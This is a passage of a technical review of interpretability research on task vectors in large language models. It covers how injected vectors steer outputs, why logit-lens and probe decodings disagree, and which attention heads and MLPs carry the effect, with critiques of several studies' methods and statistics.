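Nadaf made the most extensive case against the idea that task vectors point toward answers. The study covers 12 tasks and six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3). The tasks include giving antonyms, capitals and plurals, spelling a word backwards, and rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment. Each task has eight wordings. For capitals, these include "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =".

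For each wording, Nadaf used 15 queries to compute a vector, the difference between the average few-shot and zero-shot states. Nadaf then added these vectors to the states for new zero-shot prompts, at different layers and at strengths from 0.5 to 5.

Each of the 72 combinations of task and model counts as steerable if injection reaches more than 10% accuracy, and as decodable if the answer's first token is among the logit lens's top ten for more than 10% of queries at the best layer. Nadaf expected to find combinations that were decodable but not steerable. Only three were, all on Mistral models, while ten were steerable but not decodable. Another 58 were both steerable and decodable, and one was neither.

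The table lists the ten. "Zero-shot" is the accuracy without the vector. The last two columns come from a follow-up in which Nadaf trained a probe on the hidden states, and a control probe with shuffled answers. "Category" is the task of naming what kind of thing something is.

| Model | Task | Zero-shot | With vector | Logit lens | Probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | Capital | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 |
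| Llama base | Category | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 |
| Llama base | Colour | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 |
| Llama base | First letter | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 |
| Llama instruct | First letter | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 |
| Gemma instruct | First letter | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 |
| Gemma instruct | Colour | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 |
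| Mistral instruct | Capital | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 |
| Mistral instruct | Colour | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 |
| Mistral instruct | Synonym | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 |

The first row is the paper's main example. Injection at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B reaches 0.880, while the lens never gets above 0.056. (The 0.880 is for the best of the eight wordings, and the average over all eight is 0.665.)

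Projecting the vectors themselves onto the vocabulary worked little better. Even the vectors for plurals, past tense and Spanish translation, which reached over 90% accuracy, decoded to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model, were correct answers to any of the task's queries. The first-letter vector was a partial exception. In the base Llama model, about 82% of the vector's top tokens were single characters, though not the right letters for particular words.

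Nadaf concludes that a task vector is an instruction that the later layers carry out, and that it can work through pathways the unembedding can't decode. The first claim fits the other evidence well, but the second is much stronger and the data don't support it.

### What the comparison measures

The lens figures in the table come from runs without the vector, and in seven of the ten rows the model's accuracy in those runs is below 10%. For capitals in Llama, the gap between 0.880 and 0.056 mostly reflects the fact that the model gives the answer only with the vector.

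The other three rows concern first letters, where the scoring has a separate problem. For injection, an answer counts if it appears anywhere in the first three generated tokens (five for most tasks, ten for the sentiment task), while the lens is scored only on the first token. Tokenizers usually have different tokens for a letter with and without a space before it. Nadaf looked for the letter without the space, but after "The first letter of apple is" a model would normally produce the one with the space. The lens would then record a miss even if the model was about to answer correctly.

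The counts also depend on how accuracy is summarized across the eight wordings. The paper defines a pair as steerable if its *average* accuracy exceeds 10%, but the published counts match the *best* wording. The category task on the base version of Llama, for instance, averages only 8.5%, so it isn't steerable under the stated definition. Applying that definition to the paper's tables gives nine pairs that are steerable but not decodable and eight that are decodable but not steerable, instead of the published ten and three. The lens figures also appear to come from the best wording, so using the best wording for both measures is probably fairer, but a striking imbalance shouldn't depend on this choice.

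One of the three published reverse cases is the sentiment task on base Mistral. Nadaf scores the lens on this task by whether the hidden state leans positive or negative, and the lens was right 41.7% of the time. That is above the 10% threshold but below the 50% expected by chance.

The sentiment task probably also explains why the paper counts 10 steerable-but-not-decodable pairs in one place and 14 in another. The larger count comes from the tuned lens follow-up, which apparently scores the sentiment task by its first token, like all the other tasks. This would add one pair in each of four models. The paper lists the sentiment task among the pairs for the instruction-tuned Gemma but doesn't explain the difference between the counts.

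In that follow-up, 13 of the 14 pairs remained undecodable. The exception was first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, which rose from 0.047 to 0.128. This restricted tuned lens can't undo a rotation. With it, average readability got slightly worse in five of the six models, and it worsened most at the layers with the largest corrections.

### What the probes add

The probes found the answer in five of the ten pairs and failed in the other five, which Nadaf calls invisible to every decoder tried. Three of those five involve the colour task, on which the probe test is uninformative. A fourth involves the first-letter task in the base version of Llama.

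The fifth, synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral, points to a more general limitation. The probe must learn from scratch which hidden states go with which vocabulary token, and its test words never appear in its training data. If each word has its own answer, the correct token for a test word is usually absent from the training data too, so the probe has almost no way to predict it. A failed probe on such a task is not evidence that the answer is missing. On plurals in the base version of Llama, for example, the probe found 5.6% of the answers, while the logit lens found 70%.

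Some of the successes also warrant caution. The probe found capital cities in the base version of Llama at layer 2, which would be remarkably early, but the test set had only 18 countries and the result is the best of 16 layers. The first-letter result for Gemma is much more convincing, because different words share first letters and the probe clearly beat its control.

### Reading the states after injection

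Nadaf's readings from runs with the vector injected are a fairer test, and they differ greatly between model families. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, injecting the colour vector raised the share of colours in the lens's top ten from 1% to 92%. For antonyms, the share rose from 0% to 100%. In Llama and Gemma, injection barely changed the reading on the tasks that were steerable but not decodable. For capitals in the base version of Llama, the highest reading at any layer after the injection was 0.078.

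Nadaf suggests two mechanisms. In Mistral, the vector may cause the model to write the answer into directions that the unembedding reads. In Llama and Gemma, it may redirect attention or MLPs without leaving a readable trace.

Results at the last layer rule out the simplest form of this idea. The logit lens at that layer is identical to the model's own output step. Nadaf always let the model generate its most probable token, so if the first generated token was the start of "Paris", the lens at the last layer must also rank it first. Nadaf applied the lens at layers up to the last one (layer 32 in Llama), at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its first prediction. Yet the capital appeared in the generated text for 88% of queries and in the lens's top ten for at most 7.8%.

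The text match allows five tokens, so both figures can be right if the model usually wrote something else before the capital, such as a quotation mark or "the city of". Nadaf may also have looked for a different version of the token than the model produced, or the reading after injection may have left out the last layer or used a different injection strength. Any of these would explain the result without hidden pathways. A vector can work through attention and MLPs in the middle of the network, but by the last layer its effect on the next token has to be in directions that the unembedding converts to logits.

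Checking the exact token the model generates at each position would settle the question. It might also explain the difference between model families, because their tokenizers treat leading spaces differently.

The difference between model families is less clear-cut than it sounds. Mistral's instruction-tuned version has three pairs that were steerable but not decodable. After injection, the reading rose sharply for colours and synonyms but by only 0.08 for capitals. Across all tasks, larger rises tended to come with higher accuracy in all six models, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.88, as we would expect if successful injection usually makes the answer readable in Llama and Gemma as well as Mistral.

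Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence on Llama-3.1-8B. They injected a learned vector on the sentiment task and applied the logit lens to the resulting hidden states. Injecting the vector at layer 8 made the lens more accurate over several later layers, while injecting it at layer 24 improved accuracy immediately. Learned vectors may not behave like Nadaf's extracted ones, and the sentiment task has only two possible answers. Still, the result shows that the lens can decode answers from the same base model in which Nadaf found almost no trace of them.

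### Why the decodings disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in layer. Nadaf's vectors worked best well before the layers where the answer first becomes readable through the lens in ordinary runs, with a median gap of 12 layers and a maximum of 26. Learned vectors from early layers are also unreadable, so it is unsurprising that Nadaf's are. The learned vectors that do decode to answers come from late layers, where the model has few layers left to turn anything else into an answer.

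But depth can't be the whole explanation, because Todd and colleagues' function vectors come mostly from early and middle layers, and many still decode to sensible words. The attention heads that produce these vectors attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so averaging their outputs over many prompts would remove what is particular to each answer and keep what the answers share, such as being plural nouns. This may be why the plural vector decodes to "cards" and "helmets".

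Nadaf's vectors may lack this content because of how they were made. Every wording names the task, even without examples. "The plural of cat is" already calls for a plural, so whatever represents "plural" is partly present in both averages and cancels in the subtraction. The remainder could be closer to "give the answer now, in one word". That would also explain why the vectors lose only 2 to 6 points on average when transferred between wordings, and why they work best on tasks where the model already did fairly well without them (correlations of 0.73 to 0.87). Nobody seems to have tested this directly. One could add the plural vector to a past-tense prompt and see whether the model gives a plural or the past tense.

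The difference in scoring somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Todd and colleagues judged the top words by whether they look like outputs of the task. Nadaf counts only exact answers from the task's own list, so "helmets" would count as a failure if "helmet" wasn't in the list. But scoring can't explain why one vector gives plural nouns and the other gives "deo" and "aber", so the vectors do differ.

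A task vector is therefore most likely to point toward the answer tokens if it is a learned vector in a late layer, or if the task has a few fixed labels. In earlier layers, a task vector can overlap somewhat with the answer tokens, as the capitals vector does, but its usefulness depends largely on what the later layers do with it.

### What features does a task vector contain?

The unembedding offers only one set of directions in which to describe a vector, and every direction in it stands for a token. A sparse autoencoder offers another. It is a small network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary,

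$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i,$$

where most of the weights $f_i$ are zero and $b$ is a constant. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature and interpret it by looking at the texts on which its weight is high. A feature can represent something that no single token expresses, such as "an antonym comes next".

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used this method on task vectors from Gemma 1 2B, a small open model from Google. They obtained each vector by averaging the hidden states at the arrows of many few-shot prompts. When they fed these vectors directly to the autoencoder, it activated more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction had a weaker effect than the original vector. One reason is that the autoencoder was trained on single hidden states, and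 an average of many states looks different from any of them.

They therefore adjusted the weights to preserve the vector's effect. Starting from the autoencoder's weights $f$, they rebuilt the vector, added it to zero-shot prompts, and minimized

$$-\log p(y \mid x, f) + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second pushes unneeded weights to zero. This removed about 70% of the active features in Gemma 1 2B while keeping or improving the effect. On larger Gemma 2 models and other autoencoders, it removed 50–80%.

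Some of the remaining features were what the team calls task-execution features. In ordinary text, such a feature is most active on the token just before the model would complete the task. For example, one antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold". In few-shot prompts, 89.8% of the total activation of these features fell on the arrows, where the model has to produce an answer, and only 6.5% on the answers.

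Kharlapenko and colleagues then injected single features. Most reduced the loss on one task and had little effect on unrelated ones. Translation tasks were an exception, because they shared a general translation feature and needed a second feature to specify the language. The French vector in GPT-J similarly seemed to represent a language as well as a set of answers.

These findings favour the view that a task vector mostly represents what to do next. They don't rule out a push toward answer tokens, because the texts on which a feature is active show when the model uses it, not how its direction affects the logits. For example, a feature that is active before antonyms could also raise the logits of common antonyms. Arad and colleagues, whom Nadaf cites, found that features that are good at detecting something are rarely good at producing it.

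The fitting step also makes the result weaker evidence about the original vector. It optimizes for correct answers, so it can increase the weight of a feature that contributed little to that vector. The arrow activations are stronger evidence on this point because they come from ordinary few-shot prompts with nothing injected.

The same model also has task-detection features, which are active earlier in the prompt, where an example has just completed the task. Disabling the directions of these features also deactivated the task-execution features. The model thus seems to detect the task in the examples first, then use attention and MLPs to activate the task-execution features at the arrow where it predicts the answer.

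## Which components carry the effect to the logits?

Part of an injected vector's effect reaches the unembedding directly through the residual stream. This part is probably small for a vector injected in the middle of the network, because such a vector mostly doesn't point toward the answer tokens. The rest must come from attention heads and MLPs in later layers, which take the vector as input and add different vectors to the residual stream.

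### One vector through one attention head

At the last token, position $N$, an attention head computes a weighted sum over all positions up to that one. Leaving out normalization for the moment, its output is

$$a = \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j\,W_{OV}\,h_j.$$

The attention weights $c_j$ add up to 1 and determine how much each position contributes. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices. Researchers call it the OV circuit, and it determines what the head writes when it attends to a given state. If we add a task vector $\theta$ to the last state and the attention weights stay the same, the output gains one extra term:

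$$c_N\,W_{OV}\,\theta.$$

A head that puts almost no weight on the last position therefore passes on almost none of the task vector, whatever its OV circuit. A single head also picks up only a small part of the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, $W_{OV}$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a rank of at most 128, so it discards most directions in the hidden state.

Since $\theta$ remains in the residual stream, every head in the later layers has such a term, each with its own $W_{OV}$. The next MLPs and heads receive both $\theta$ and the output of these heads. An MLP has no separate term for $\theta$, because it is nonlinear and its response to $\theta$ depends on the rest of the state.

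Normalization and attention complicate the picture. A head's input is the normalized state, and the injection can change both its scale and the attention weights. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the root mean square of the last state before and after the injection, $c_j$ and $c'_j$ the attention weights, $g$ the gains, and $n_j$ the normalized states at earlier positions, which an injection at the last token can't change. In the first layer after the injection, the head's output changes by

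$$a' - a = \frac{c'_N}{s'}W_{OV}(g*\theta) + \left(\frac{c'_N}{s'}-\frac{c_N}{s}\right)W_{OV}(g*h_N) + \sum_{j<N}(c'_j-c_j)\,W_{OV}\,n_j.$$

The first term is the OV term with its proper scale. Apart from that scale, it is the same for every query, so it can't pick out the right capital by itself. The middle term rescales what the head already read from the last state. The sum at the end covers shifts in attention. If the vector makes a head attend to "France" instead of a punctuation mark, the head brings information about France to the last position, even if none of that information was in the vector.

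### Rebuilding the effect from the heads

Yang and colleagues tested whether the OV terms alone account for a learned task vector's effect. They took a vector trained for the middle layer, multiplied it by the OV circuit of every head in the later layers, and added up the results:

$$\theta_{OV} = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{k} W_{OV}^{l',k}\,\theta.$$

They rescaled this sum to the norm of $\theta$, injected it at the original layer in place of $\theta$, and measured accuracy on zero-shot prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rescaled sum restored much of the gain from the original vector. It also worked in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, but not in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B or Llama-3-70B. Model size can't explain the difference, since the failures include both the largest model and one of the smaller ones.

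The main version of the test also added $\theta$ itself to the final state, to restore the part that travels straight down the residual stream. Leaving this out made almost no difference in any model, which supports the idea that a middle-layer vector has little direct effect on the logits.

The sum leaves out attention weights and normalization. Yang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that an attention weight is only a number that multiplies the OV term. Such a number doesn't change the direction of a single head's output, but weights that differ between heads change the direction of the sum. Suppose two heads have OV terms of $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, and give the last position weights of 0.9 and 0.05. Their weighted sum is $(3.6, 0.2)$. Without the weights, the sum is $(4, 4)$, which points 42 degrees away, and rescaling it to the norm of $\theta$ doesn't correct the direction.

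In an ordinary run, the OV terms appear one after another in the later layers, but the test injects their sum at the beginning, so all the later heads and MLPs process it again. High accuracy therefore shows that $\theta_{OV}$ works as a task vector, which is weaker than showing that OV circuits carry the effect of $\theta$ to the logits. If $\theta_{OV}$ pointed in nearly the same direction as $\theta$, for example, the test would succeed whichever route the effect takes. The cosine between the two vectors would be a useful check.

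Yang and colleagues also tried a version closer to an ordinary run, computing a separate sum for each layer and injecting it at that layer. Accuracy was lower. They suspect that the scale of hidden states varies so much between layers that it is hard to choose a suitable norm for each sum. In an ordinary run, the attention weights and the normalization set that norm, but the test discards both. The explanation is plausible, but the version with more realistic timing still provides less support for the OV account.

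### The heads that matter most

A second experiment by Yang and colleagues removes heads instead of imitating them. With the task vector injected, they gave each later head a saliency score,

$$|a| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}\right|,$$

where $a$ is the head's output at the last token and $p$ the probability of the correct answer. The score estimates how much $p$ would change if the head wrote nothing. They set the outputs of the top 10% of heads to zero and compared the result with removing a random 10%. In Llama-3.1-8B, with the vector at layer 16, that is about 50 of roughly 500 heads.

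Removing the high-scoring heads reduced accuracy far more than removing random ones in all eight models, including the three where the reconstruction failed. The effect of a task vector therefore depends on a minority of heads. It is less clear whether these heads pass on the vector itself. The score identifies heads that matter for the correct answer while the vector is present, including any that only move "France" to the last position. Removing such a head would also reduce accuracy on few-shot prompts with no injected vector, so running the same ablation on those prompts would help to separate heads that respond to the vector from heads needed for any correct answer.

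In every model, many of the key heads lie in the layers just after the injection. In Llama-3.1-8B, their share rises again in the last layers. Yang and colleagues interpret the early group as the entry points for the vector and the late group as heads that incorporate its effects into the output. This late rise also appears in Llama-3-70B, Llama-2-13B and the other two small Llama 3 models, but not in Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-32B or Yi-34B, so a task vector can work without a late group.

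The key heads also attend less to the first token of the prompt than randomly chosen heads do, and more to the last few tokens, where the vector is. The random heads put much of their attention on the first token, a common pattern called an attention sink, which often means that a head is doing little. Yang and colleagues first saw this difference on a single film review and then confirmed it on the whole SST-2 test set, in all eight models. The OV term predicts it, since a head can pass on the vector only in proportion to $c_N$. But the difference also makes the random heads a rather weak control, because removing heads that contribute little would not hurt performance much anyway.

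### What the MLPs contribute

The OV reconstruction didn't recover the full accuracy of the learned vector, so Yang and colleagues checked whether MLPs account for the gap. They fed $\theta$ into each later MLP, summed the outputs and injected the sum. This recovered much less of the effect than the OV sum did, and combining the two sums was no better than using the OV sum alone. They conclude that nonlinearity and side effects of the injection, such as changed attention weights, cause the gap, not the MLPs.

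This test is a poor one for MLPs, because it gives them the vector without the hidden state. Consider a neuron with the output

$$\max(0,\; x + y - 1.5),$$

where $x$ is 1 if the state represents "give the capital" and $y$ is 1 if it represents France. With only the task or only the country, the output is 0. With both it is 0.5, and the neuron can then raise the logit of "Paris". Feeding in the task vector by itself would give 0, although this neuron does exactly what the task requires. The relevant quantity is the difference between the MLP's output with the vector and without it, for the same query:

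$$\mathrm{MLP}(h+\theta) - \mathrm{MLP}(h).$$

Earlier work on smaller models gives MLPs a larger role. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used the logit lens on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. When the prompt contained one example and a question about Poland's capital, the top token after layer 18 was "Poland", and the MLP in layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw".

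They saved the MLP output that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and tested whether it would work in other prompts. The new prompts repeated a string of unrelated words ending in a country, such as "table mug free China", and stopped just before the country was due again. Nothing in them called for a capital. When they replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction.

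The saved vector replaced those MLPs' outputs, so the MLPs couldn't have looked up the capital of China. Most likely, the step from a country to its capital is similar for many countries, so adding one fixed vector works for all of them. Older word embeddings were well known to have this property. The explanation also fits Todd and colleagues' argument that adding a fixed vector can't produce antonyms in both directions. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as country to capital.

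The success rates were modest. Across the whole dataset, the correct word became the top prediction for 21.3% of capitals, 53.5% of words to capitalize and 7.8% of past-tense verbs. On average, the right capital rose from about 10th to 3rd place. The vector had no real effect for 37% of the countries, and it sometimes produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. In the larger GPT-J, the effect was strong for capitalizing but weaker for the other two tasks. These results show that an MLP can write a reusable update that applies a task, but not that models usually apply tasks this way.

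Merullo and colleagues also found that disabling a set of middle and late MLPs did comparatively little harm when the answer was already in the prompt, but that these layers were crucial when the model had to recall the answer from training. A "give the capital" vector on a zero-shot prompt requires this kind of recall. A sentiment vector, which has to promote one of two common words, may depend on MLPs much less, so it would be useful to run the reconstruction tests on each task separately.

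*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) traces the same kind of recall through the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. The prompts were sentences like "As we all know, the capital of France is", with 15 wordings and 15 countries. Two heads, in layers 9 and 10, bring the country's name to the last token. The layer 9 head also does part of the lookup, because its OV circuit turns some countries into their capitals. The capital ranks above the country only after the MLP in layer 10.

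Yet that MLP's output hardly points toward either word. Its cosine similarity is 0.048 with the country's unembedding row and 0.034 with the capital's, and both words have a probability of about zero under the logit lens. Such a vector can still decide between them. Let the rows be $(1, 0, 0)$ for the country and $(0, 1, 0)$ for the capital, and let the state be $(2, 1.8, 0)$, so that the country has the higher logit. An MLP output of $(0.1, 0.5, 10)$ has cosines of only 0.01 and 0.05 with the two rows, but adding it gives $(2.1, 2.3, 10)$, and the capital now has the higher logit. The third coordinate makes up nearly all of the added vector but can't change the order of the two words. The order changes because the first two coordinates raise the capital's logit by 0.4 more than the country's.

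In the real model, the cosine similarity is slightly higher for the country, even though the capital ends up with the higher logit. Lv and colleagues note, for the state after this MLP, that a logit also depends on the length of the unembedding row, which cosine similarity ignores.

To isolate the relevant part of the MLP's output, Lv and colleagues projected it onto the plane spanned by the two rows and compared the projection with the direction from the country to the capital. The cosine was 0.361, which would mean little on any one prompt because a random direction in a plane has a cosine at least that high more than a third of the time. They then modelled the output as a weighted sum of the heads' outputs and the incoming state, plus a constant. The constant's projection had a cosine of 0.946 with that direction, which agrees well with the fixed update in GPT-2 Medium. The same calculation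 for layer 27 of GPT-2 Large gave 0.821, though they caution that other MLPs can behave differently and need individual study.

Some components lower the probability of the correct answer. In GPT-2 Small, the attention heads in the last layer mix frequent words such as "and" into the state, and the last MLP moves the state toward an average token. Suppressing both raised the average probability of the correct capital from 5.53% to 25.93%. Lv and colleagues see these effects as protection against overconfidence, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

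These results come mainly from small, old models and from ordinary prompts rather than injected task vectors. The weak MLP reconstruction in newer models doesn't contradict them, because the older experiments used outputs that the MLPs had computed from complete hidden states. More recently, in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, Shu (2026) added vectors that represent how facts like "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" are related, and measured their effect on the choice of the right colour. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect through attention alone was negative, while paths through both attention and MLPs partly offset it. If a task vector behaves similarly, summing only what the attention heads pass on could give a very inaccurate estimate of its effect.

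### Heads that raise all answers and heads that choose one

The components that carry the effect contribute to the logits in different ways. A model with examples in its prompt has to work out which answers are possible and which of them fits the query. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the heads responsible for each step and called them task-recognition heads and task-learning heads, respectively.

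They gave each head two scores, based on its output $a$ at the last token of a few-shot prompt. The task-recognition score is the norm of the part of $a$ that lies in the space spanned by the labels' unembedding rows,

$$\|P\,a\|,$$

where $P$ projects onto that space. The task-learning score is the average logit gap that the head creates between the correct label $y^*$ and the wrong labels $y'$, divided by the recognition score:

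$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y'}\; a\cdot(u_{y^*}-u_{y'})}{\|P\,a\|}.$$

The division matters because many heads raise the correct label's logit by raising the logits of all the labels. Choosing heads by the correct label's logit alone mostly produced task-recognition heads again.

The scores don't separate the two roles perfectly. In the four-dimensional example, the rows for "positive" and "negative" were $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0, 0)$. A head that writes $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ raises both labels, one that writes $(-3, 0, 0, 0)$ lowers both, and one that writes $(0, 3, 0, 0)$ raises "positive" and lowers "negative", but all three have a recognition score of 3. The learning score doesn't depend on the size of a head's output. If "positive" is correct, heads that write $(0, 3, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1, 0, 0)$ both score 2.

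Ablation gives better evidence of what the heads do. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B with eight examples in the prompt and seven classification datasets. The team removed the top 3% of heads of each kind, about 30 of 1,024, and measured both accuracy and the share of outputs that were one of the task's labels, whether correct or not.

- Without the task-recognition heads, the share of outputs that were labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it.
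- Without the task-learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but the share of labels by only about 10%. The model still gave a label but was worse at choosing the right one.

Changing the examples gave similar results. When the team scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no rule to learn, removing the task-learning heads had almost no effect, while removing the task-recognition heads still greatly reduced accuracy. When they swapped the labels in the examples, removing the task-learning heads raised accuracy, as expected if those heads had been applying the swapped rule.

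The evidence is mixed on whether task-recognition heads are tied to particular label words. Removing them did little harm when the labels were replaced with numbers, which suggests that they are. But in the Llama models, removing the heads found on SST-2, whose labels are "positive" and "negative", also brought accuracy close to zero on two datasets with labels such as "true" and "false". Number labels may depend on other heads.

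Task-recognition heads also attend more to the labels in the examples and lie in deeper layers, while task-learning heads attend mostly to the query and lie earlier. Readings of the hidden states show the same order, with the model choosing between answers before it has recognized the task. The correct label's logit rises above those of the wrong labels after only a few layers, but irrelevant tokens have higher logits than all the labels until much later. On a sentiment task, a late task vector may therefore only need to raise both labels' logits.

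Yang, Cho and Inoue built function vectors from task-recognition heads and from task-learning heads, then added them to zero-shot prompts at the middle layer. On classification, the vectors from task-recognition heads raised Llama-3-8B to about its few-shot accuracy, while those from task-learning heads helped much less. This would be expected if most zero-shot mistakes are outputs that aren't labels. In the two Qwen models, vectors from task-learning heads worked just as well as those from task-recognition heads. Those models already had a zero-shot accuracy above 20%, so they had less to gain from help recognizing labels.

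The order was reversed when the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, where there is no fixed set of answers. Another language model rated the reviews, and vectors from task-learning heads scored highest in most models. (In Yi-34B, injection made the reviews worse.)

Task-recognition heads are probably not the key heads that respond to an injected vector. They get much of their information from the labels in the examples, which a zero-shot prompt lacks. An injected vector built from their outputs supplies what they would have written, and the heads and MLPs in later layers then turn it into logits.

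## Do later layers rotate the task vector or lengthen it?

Later layers respond to an injected task vector, and by the final layer the sum of the vector and these responses can differ from the original vector in direction, length or both. Yang and colleagues studied this sum on the SST-2 sentiment task and concluded that the later layers turn a vector injected early toward the labels but mostly lengthen one injected late.

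They injected learned task vectors at layers 8 and 24 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured three things at every layer: the accuracy of the logit lens, the logit difference between the correct and the wrong label, and task alignment, which is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states and the labels' unembedding rows. All three showed the delay described earlier for the lens, improving only several layers after the early injection but immediately after the late one. In both cases, the measurements moved toward those from prompts with examples.

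The team repeated the measurements with an injection at every second layer and found that the behaviour switches between layers 18 and 20. At about the same depth, lens accuracy and task alignment on prompts with examples begin to rise well above their zero-shot values, even without an injection.

Yang and colleagues attribute the delay to the layers in between, which they say need to turn the vector. But the model may put answers into a readable form only from about layer 18 onward, wherever the answers come from, which would hide an early vector's effect from the lens until then. Moving the injection from layer 4 to layer 12 would help test these explanations. The improvement should begin about eight layers later if turning a vector takes a certain number of layers, but at the same layer as before if the depth itself matters. The behaviour of prompts with examples gives some support to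 the depth explanation, though both could be partly right.

### One matrix for all the later layers

To study the turning directly, Yang and colleagues replaced the later layers with a single matrix. Let $\Delta_i$ be the last hidden state for prompt $i$ with the vector $\theta$ injected, minus the last hidden state without it. If the later layers act linearly on the vector, and in the same way for every prompt, there is a matrix $W$ with

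$$\Delta_i \approx W\theta \quad\text{for every prompt } i.$$

They fitted a separate $W$ for each injection layer. The obvious method would be to inject $\theta$ into many prompts, record the changes and look for the matrix that predicts them best. This fails, because every prompt then tests $W$ on the same input. The data determine only the output $W\theta$, and infinitely many matrices give that output. Weight decay, a penalty on large entries, selects the smallest of them:

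$$W = c\,\bar\Delta\,\theta^{\top},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $c$ a constant. This matrix turns any input into a multiple of $\bar\Delta$ and ignores everything in the input except its component along $\theta$.

The remedy is to inject a slightly different vector into each prompt. The team added random noise $z_i$ with half the length of the task vector and minimized

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|W(\theta + z_i) - \Delta_i\big\|^2,$$

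together with a small amount of weight decay, with $\Delta_i$ now measured for the noisy vector. The noise points in a new direction each time, so the fit also gets information about how the layers treat vectors other than $\theta$.

They then tested $W$ by using it to construct a new task vector. Leaving out the final normalization, a vector $v$ at the injection layer changes the logit of a label with unembedding row $u$ by

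$$u\cdot Wv = (W^{\top}u)\cdot v.$$

So $W^{\top}u$ is the label's unembedding row carried back to the injection layer. Among all vectors of a given length, the one that points along

$$W^{\top}(u_{\text{pos}}+u_{\text{neg}})$$

should raise the sum of the two labels' logits the most. Yang and colleagues scaled this proxy vector to the length of $\theta$ and injected it instead of $\theta$. At most layers of Llama-3.1-8B it was about as accurate as the original.

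A task vector may come from any layer, but the unembedding belongs to the last layer, so comparing them directly can mislead. Carrying the rows back addresses this problem, which *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) also identifies. That paper instead uses the original vector's products with the label rows to define a separate geometry for each layer, without modelling the layers in between.

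The proxy's success is hard to interpret, even with the noise. Without noise, $W^{\top}u$ would be a multiple of $\theta$ for any $u$, so the test would compare $\theta$ with itself. Noise reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because every noisy copy contains all of $\theta$ while the noise is spread over 4,096 dimensions. The data's squared length along $\theta$ is therefore about 16,000 times its squared length along any other single direction.

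This can favour the proxy. Suppose the layers are exactly linear, the true carried-back direction has a cosine of 0.3 with $\theta$, and the fit picks the smallest matrix that matches 1,000 noisy copies. The copies span only about a quarter of the dimensions, so the fit keeps about a quarter of the squared length of the part at right angles to $\theta$, but almost all of the part along $\theta$. The proxy's cosine with $\theta$ is then about 0.54 instead of 0.3, and a high accuracy would partly reflect this extra resemblance to a vector that already works. Reporting the cosine between the proxy and $\theta$ would show how serious the problem is.

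The proxy's job is also easy because its formula treats both labels alike. It is designed to raise "positive" and "negative" together and leave the choice between them to the rest of the hidden state. That is probably enough on SST-2. The proxy can succeed even if the layers are nonlinear, because a step in the direction of the average slope usually raises the output of a nonlinear system too, a fact that gradient descent also relies on.

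### Does the fitted matrix predict accuracy?

Yang and colleagues offer a further check. For each layer they used $W$ to estimate how far the proxy's effect on the label logits differs from that of the original vector:

$$\frac{\|U W(\theta-\hat\theta)\|}{\|U W\theta\|},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the proxy and $U$ contains the two label rows. If $W$ is a good model of the later layers, proxies with a smaller estimated difference should be more accurate. Across the 32 injection layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the estimated difference and the proxy's accuracy was −0.49, with a p-value of 0.004.

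The correlation has the right sign, but at −0.49 it accounts for only 24% of the variation in accuracy. The evidence is also weaker than the p-value of 0.004 suggests, because that value was calculated as if the 32 layers were independent, and neighbouring layers tend to behave alike. Depth alone could produce the correlation. Learned task vectors generally become less accurate in later layers, so if the estimated difference also grows with depth, it will correlate with accuracy however poor $W$ is. Dividing each proxy's accuracy by the original vector's accuracy at the same layer would remove most of this effect.

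### Too few examples for the theorem

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem that bounds the error of the fitted matrix. The true matrix, in their setup, is the Jacobian of the later layers. To estimate it with a failure probability of at most about $2\delta$, the theorem assumes that the number of noisy copies satisfies

$$n \ge C_0\,d\,\log\frac{2d}{\delta},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $C_0$ a constant that the proof doesn't specify. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 49,000 times $C_0$.

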